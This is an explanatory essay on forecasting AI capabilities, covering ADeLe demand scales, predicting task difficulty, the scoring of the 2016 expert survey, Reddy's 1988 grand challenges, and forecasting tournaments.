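To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. A time horizon is based on the same idea, with working time in place of the level of demand.

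An ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of questions than an ordinary test score does. Llama answered 62% of these science questions correctly. If a benchmark designer added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

A forecaster can then compare the two sets of ratings. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that gap. The comparison also gives a reason for the failure, which an average over 23 statements does not.

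To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models, using the 18 demands and a rating of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared these classifiers with a language model they had trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the words. The table gives the average AUC.

| Classifier's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
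|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted success no better than the trained language model did, but they held up better on new benchmarks. There, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by about 4 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that a few understandable features can predict success on unfamiliar work.

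The predictions were weakest for the strongest model in the study on new benchmarks, which is where forecasters most need them. The AUC for that model, OpenAI's o1, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is because their collection had too few questions hard enough for the best models. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scales need harder questions and levels above 5. ADeLe also covers only text, so it can't be used to predict how well AI systems will drive.

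The scales can settle some disputes caused by vague wording. Researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the two sides often cited tests at different levels of demand. A model can pass the easier reasoning tests and fail the harder ones. Whether AI will learn to reason is therefore a poor forecasting question. Whether a model will reach level 6 in logical reasoning by 2028 would be a good one, but someone would first have to define level 6.

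### Rating workplace activities

Prunty and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, adapted the method for employers in August 2026. They tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 benchmark questions and asked 410 employees which mental abilities their work required. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most.

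The suitability score is a weighted average of a system's abilities on a logarithmic scale. Suppose employees give language 70% of the points for an activity and planning 30%. A system that scores 4 for language and 2 for planning gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, and one that scores 4 for both gets 4.

These scores can be used to compare systems, but not to predict whether any system will succeed. Proofreading a menu and proofreading a peace treaty might both be 70% language and 30% planning, so they would get the same score, although the treaty requires far more of both abilities. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would have preferred to rate the demands of real work directly, as ADeLe does for benchmark questions, but suitable collections of workplace tasks mostly don't exist.

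The scores were also little help in identifying which activities suit AI best. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and the order of the other systems barely changed. For almost every activity, employees put much of the weight on the same few abilities, including planning, memory and language. An employer could use the scores to choose which system to try, but not which job to give it.

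People may also misjudge what their work requires, because they don't notice abilities they use automatically. Few employees chose spatial reasoning, for example. And an AI system may do the work differently from a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where people rely heavily on planning but a model may succeed by recognising patterns.

### Predicting difficulty in advance

Two studies from 2026 measured how well features predict which tasks AI agents will fail. Both used item response theory, which BRIDGE used to estimate task lengths, to estimate each task's difficulty from agents' results. They then tried to predict that difficulty from information available before any agent had attempted the task.

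Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including software, mathematics, web browsing and office work. One of their features was a language model's uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out some reasoning about the task, and smaller models then read it. At each word, the researchers calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability the small model gives to each possible next word. If the model is certain of the next word, H is 0. If it is split evenly between two words, H is 0.69. They expected that harder tasks would leave the model more uncertain, or uncertain in different places.

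They measured success by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within each benchmark, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the predicted order is exactly right.

| Features | Similar tasks in the training data | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.399 means ordering about 64% of task pairs correctly, and 0.225 means about 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

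These figures look much worse than ADeLe's, partly because the standard is stricter. Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can be misleading when it combines attempts by strong and weak agents. Suppose a strong agent completes 80% of its tasks and a weak one 20%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks can still get an AUC of 0.80 by scoring every attempt by the strong agent above every attempt by the weak one. On their real data, treating all tasks as equally difficult gave an AUC of 0.715, and using the true difficulties gave 0.937.

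ADeLe avoids this problem by testing each model separately, so the same forecaster would get an AUC of 0.5. But a forecaster may still get a higher AUC by telling an easy benchmark from a hard one, which Krsteski and Meyer designed their measure to exclude.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) studied four programming benchmarks. Its AUCs combine results from different agents, so they are meaningful only when compared with a baseline that ignores the task. The most useful features came from a language model that graded each task on points such as how much specialised knowledge it needs.

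| Test | Agent's or model's average only | Best task features | Ceiling with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from a familiar benchmark (four benchmarks) | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Unseen benchmark: SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Unseen benchmark: GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

On the unseen benchmarks, the best features closed a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Some of that gain may come from better estimates of the agents' abilities rather than from the tasks. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate.

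The language model that graded the tasks also saw each task's tests and a correct solution. When it saw only the problem statement, the AUC for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.845 to 0.786. Unlike a benchmark designer, someone forecasting when AI will cure a disease has no correct solution to show the model.

Difficulty also depends on things that no description of the task reveals. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two problems discussed in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. One left out information that agents needed and was much harder than predicted, with a success rate of 9%. The other showed signs that models had seen it in training and was easier than predicted, with a success rate of 72%. Two examples are weak evidence, but looking for large gaps between predicted and real difficulty could be an easy way to find tasks that deserve a closer look.

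### Forecasts about new kinds of task

For a new kind of task, the relevant figures are those for unseen benchmarks, and they justify only small adjustments. A forecaster who has no idea which of two unfamiliar tasks will be harder for AI could reasonably use the tasks' features to go from 50% to about 60% confidence in one answer, but not to 90%.

Simple features seem safer than complicated ones. When Krsteski and Meyer compared statistical methods, the most flexible one did best on familiar benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.475, and worst on unseen ones, with 0.130. Plain linear regression scored 0.451 and 0.295. In Ge and colleagues' study, adding a numerical summary of the text to the language model's grades helped on most familiar benchmarks but hurt on both unseen ones. The flexible methods had probably learned the quirks of particular benchmarks, such as their wording. A forecaster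 who scores tasks on a few criteria she can explain therefore loses little accuracy on new kinds of task and may gain some.

Features may work better for comparing different kinds of task. Both 2026 studies tested whether a method could order tasks within one benchmark, where the tasks tend to be alike. Forecasters more often compare tasks as different as Go and market entry. Across all the tasks in Krsteski and Meyer's data, the average difficulty of a task's benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the task's own difficulty, so much of the variation in difficulty is between kinds of task. They did not test whether features could predict that average for a new benchmark. The closest evidence is ADeLe's results on new benchmarks, which are fairly good.

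All these studies predict how existing models will do on new tasks, while most forecasts are about future models. A forecaster could measure how fast models' abilities are rising on ADeLe's scales and estimate when they will meet a task's demands. This assumes that the trend will continue and that the scales will still describe what makes tasks hard for AI. A new method can change what makes a task hard, as machine learning did for driving.

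If a task already exists in digital form, running a current model on some examples is usually better than relying on the task's features. Ge and colleagues found something similar when they estimated a new agent's ability. Knowing which language model and software the agent used helped about as much as seeing its results on ten randomly chosen tasks. Once they had results from about 40 tasks, that knowledge made almost no difference.

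## Expert surveys that date AI milestones

A task's features can suggest whether it will be hard for AI, but they are little help in predicting when AI will do it. In some surveys, AI researchers estimate the dates directly. Researchers can consider factors that no rubric covers, such as which methods are improving and which problems their colleagues want to work on. The best-known survey of this kind took place in 2016, so many of its answers can now be checked.

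### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The survey included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning at the video game StarCraft 2. Each respondent saw four tasks, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could build the system within a year, as in the later survey of 2,778 researchers.

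Respondents to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) answered one of two forms of the question. Some estimated how many years it would take until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both forms, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026.

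### Scoring the first five and a half years

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the answers to the first form (Levermore, 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*). Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he subtracted one year because a milestone counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could build the system within a year. He counted a milestone as met only if someone had publicly achieved it.

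He rounded each probability down to the last one whose date had passed. Researchers gave good translation a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven, for example, so after five and a half years it counted as 10%. Anything lower also counted as 10%. His published verdicts give this result:

| Rounded probability | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
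| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to happen, and he judged that ten had.

His first score was 0.19. After readers objected, he changed StarCraft to unmet and "explain a game-playing program's moves" to met. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The explanation milestone had a forecast of 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the whole change in the score.

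Levermore also tested whether the researchers were generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. He calculated that they would have scored 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away and 0.29 if all had been 1.5 times closer, both worse than their actual score. Recalculating from the published dates with the same rounding throughout gives 0.24 and 0.25, so the gaps are smaller, but the original dates still did best.

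But a score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 someone would have scored by giving every task the same 28% chance, which also amounts to nine expected milestones. Rounding doesn't explain the small difference, because estimating the researchers' exact probabilities by drawing straight lines between their dates gives them 0.22 as well. They were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but showed little skill at picking which ones.

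Levermore was more positive. He randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he tried only one random arrangement, and it scored worse than average. With his rounding, the average over all possible arrangements is 0.27, and about one in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. Shuffled forecasts are also easier to beat than a forecast of 28% for every task, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

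### Disputed verdicts

One person made all these judgements, and many were debatable. In the forum discussion of Levermore's post, readers disagreed about at least six milestones. One was writing simple Python code when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A language model has seen sorting programs in its training data, so it passes only if "given" refers to the instructions and not also to training. For transcription, the standard was a "typical human" in a noisy room, but most published comparisons were with professional transcribers.

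Levermore did not count the high-school essay milestone as met because he had found no convincing example of a chatbot's essay getting high marks. A reader then pointed to work by Bing's new chatbot. Levermore agreed that it passed, but it had come out a few weeks after his deadline. Counting it would raise the number of milestones met to 11 and worsen the score to 0.24.

Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. If five more of the tasks with a 10% forecast had been met, the score would be 0.34. If three of the six he counted as met in that group had not been, it would be 0.14. Uncertainty about which milestones were met therefore affects the score more than the differences between the forecasts he compared.

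### Text came sooner, games and robots later

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. AI had not yet done four tasks that the researchers had given a 50% chance of being done by then. Three were games and the fourth was folding laundry. Most of the six tasks that AI did earlier than expected involved language or code, such as answering open-ended questions.

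These surprises were related. Nobody had a modern large language model in 2016, and this one kind of model later answered questions, wrote code and explained moves in games.

Progress in games may have been slow because several of these milestones limited how much a system could practise. One required it to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and another to beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they had. Games usually come with a clear objective and a simulator, but these limits take away much of the simulator's advantage.

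Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had no such limit. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years. According to Levermore, it hadn't done so mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried. If that is the reason, the forecast may have been right, because the researchers were asked whether a laboratory could do it, which nobody can observe without an attempt. Levermore's stricter standard therefore probably understated the researchers' accuracy.

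In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scores ten of her own predictions. In January she gave an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year. By August AI seemed able to do every part of the job, but there was no documented case of it organising a whole party. Two AI models that helped her with the scoring gave conflicting answers on whether it had probably happened somewhere.

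### Folding laundry

The laundry milestone asks a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. It is a standard example of Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. A crumpled shirt can take countless shapes, and the robot can see only part of it and has to pick up one layer of fabric without the layer beneath.

Researchers who answered with dates gave this milestone a 10% chance by mid-2018, a 50% chance by late 2021 and a 90% chance by mid-2026. In February 2023, Levermore judged that it had not been met. In 2024 the US company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, so at least part of the task was possible by then.

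A demonstration like this doesn't show how the robot compares with a shop employee. A fair test would time both on the same pile of crumpled clothes and have someone grade the results without knowing who folded what. Without such a result, the milestone should count as unconfirmed in November 2026. If it was unmet by the deadline, the 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.81.

Passing the test would also fall well short of doing the laundry, because a household robot would have to find the clothes, sort them, work the machine and put everything away in a home it had never seen. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, proposed a much harder goal for the 2020s, a nursing home where robots and other smart equipment provide 90% of the care.

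### How the wording changes the answer

Researchers who were asked for a probability instead of a date gave the laundry milestone a 55% chance of being met within ten years, while their colleagues' dates implied a 90% chance by the same deadline. The survey assigned the two forms of the question at random. If the milestone was not met by then, a 55% forecast would have a squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.81 for a 90% forecast.

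For six tasks, including laundry, the researchers who were asked for dates said AI would have a 90% chance of success in exactly ten years. Those who were asked for probabilities put the ten-year chance at between 40% and 70%. The gap was smaller for the 15 tasks to which the first group gave a 50% chance in ten years. The second group gave a lower probability for seven of these, the same for five and a higher one for three. People seem either to name dates that are too early when asked when they will be nearly sure, or to avoid high probabilities when asked for a number.

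Only about 15 people answered each form of the laundry question, so some of that gap could be due to chance. But Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger survey in 2023. Respondents who gave dates saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the probabilities other respondents gave implied 34 years.

The date a survey produces also depends on how its answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. The published date for even odds of full automation was 2047, based on the question about tasks. Including the question about occupations and using the median respondent instead of an average moved the date to 2073. Adamczewski recommends also showing how much researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation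 by 2048.

### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

No one seems to have published a scoring of all 20 forecasts that were due by mid-2026. The table covers eight of them and two longer-range forecasts. Its verdicts are new judgements, not those of Levermore or the survey's organisers.

| Task | Even odds expected by | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Probably met | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
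| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2023 | Met | Chatbots with web search do this routinely |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Probably met | Models write far longer programs, but the wording is disputed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Probably met | Models handle most common languages well |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Early 2026 | Met | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
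| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not shown | Laboratories seem to have had little interest |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not shown | A timed comparison is missing |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Very probably met | Several systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad |
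| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | Partly met | AI has settled many open problems, but people had posed them |

These ten tasks are not a random sample, so a Brier score for them would mean little. But they suggest that the pattern of 2023 has continued, with language milestones met and milestones in games and robotics lagging.

The largest errors are in mathematics. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance that AI would match the best Putnam students within ten years at 5%. Researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Wei's rule about checkable answers would have been a better guide than the average expert's forecast.

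Later surveys did not clearly improve on the first. Grace and colleagues could compare the new forecasts with those from 2016 for 18 of the tasks, and 15 of these forecasts had moved later. One reader in the forum discussion called the 2022 forecasts "total garbage", partly because researchers gave future dates for something AI could already do. The organisers had kept all the old tasks, including any that AI had already mastered. Asking how many years something will take may lead people to assume it hasn't happened yet.

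### The 1988 grand challenges

An older list shows how such goals fare over a longer period. In his 1988 presidential address to the main American association for AI, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Raj Reddy set out challenges for the next thirty years. Mani reviewed six of them in 2021:

- **A world champion chess machine:** complete, with Deep Blue's victory in 1997.
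- **A telephone that translates:** mostly done, through apps such as Google Translate.
- **A car that avoids accidents:** more than halfway.
- **Mathematical discovery:** only minor discoveries.
- **Systems that organise their own learning:** moderate progress.
- **Systems that replicate themselves**, such as a factory in space that makes its own parts: very little progress.

Reddy gave no probabilities, so nobody can score him as a forecaster. The verdicts are also uncertain. Mani considered the car unfinished, but in the 2019 lecture *Grand Challenges in AI*, Reddy listed it among the challenges already decided. They disagree partly about what the goal was. Reddy had originally called for a fall of 80% to 90% in the rate of fatal accidents. US deaths per mile driven fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, and airbags and seat belts account for some of that drop.

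Progress on the list has also been uneven since Mani's review. AI has produced much more than minor discoveries in mathematics. One of Reddy's examples of self-organised learning was a program that reads a first-year physics textbook and answers questions about it, which language models can now do. Another was a machine that assembles an appliance after watching a mechanic, which is much more like the laundry problem.

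### Forecasting benchmarks and their effects

Shorter-term forecasts with numerical answers are easier to score. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers.

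The forecasts were only a little better than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, so they typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread over the plausible range would have. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusually early for the site.

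In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 volunteers made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
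| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and the benchmark's faulty tests may have made the predicted score almost impossible to reach honestly.

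The volunteers did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory, overestimating public concern and badly underestimating revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth many of them assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

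It isn't clear that AI researchers have an advantage in such forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. In the institute's later panel, superforecasters and experts also gave similar forecasts of METR's 80% horizon for 2026, and both were probably too low.

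### Tasks that are easy to specify

Survey designers need milestones that people can later check. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) describes its 32 tasks as "relatively well specified". Cotra notes in her August review that tasks chosen for this quality also tend to be easier for AI. Progress on such a list may therefore overstate progress on work in general, which is a problem of construct validity.

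On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline that human experts set. The best AI system scored 1.13 in 2025, and the volunteers in the AI Digest survey predicted this almost perfectly. But the benchmark's seven problems give quick, clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate research, which is the question the volunteers cared about most.

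AI Impacts makes a related point about the 2016 survey. The milestone for mathematics was proving publishable theorems, and the survey's organisers would expect AI to replace mathematicians later, because the job includes other tasks. Readers who compare the date for a task in one field with the date for an occupation in another may wrongly conclude that the second field is harder.

### When the definition of intelligence changes

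People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might sometimes be bored with chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, and few people now think that chess requires general intelligence.

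This was a reasonable change of mind, because Deep Blue was good evidence about what chess requires. But it would be unreasonable to judge an old forecast differently because of that change. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion, not a thinking machine, and their prediction came true 30 years late. The AI effect is a bigger problem for forecasts that use words like "human-level", which people can redefine after each success.

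Survey designers also change how they define the milestone. An earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2016 the organisers asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, partly because they feared respondents had taken the earlier wording to mean something modest. The median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. Because the 2016 question was harder, the later date doesn't by itself show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

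### From the next few years to the next few decades

Tournament organisers often hope that a good record on short-term questions will show which forecasters to trust on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists this as one aim of its 2022 tournament. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, but that range is far too short to support a forecast for 2050.

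The same researchers made both short-range and long-range forecasts in the 2016 survey. They were about right on the total number of milestones reached after five and a half years, but their even-odds date for the Putnam competition was probably more than two decades too late. This shows that a group can be well calibrated over a few years and badly wrong over a longer period, though one task picked out after the event can't show that long-range forecasts are generally too late.

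The long-range forecasts have also been unstable. The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, which took place 14 months later and after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. If one product could change researchers' expectations that much, the earlier agreement between surveys was weak evidence that their date was right.
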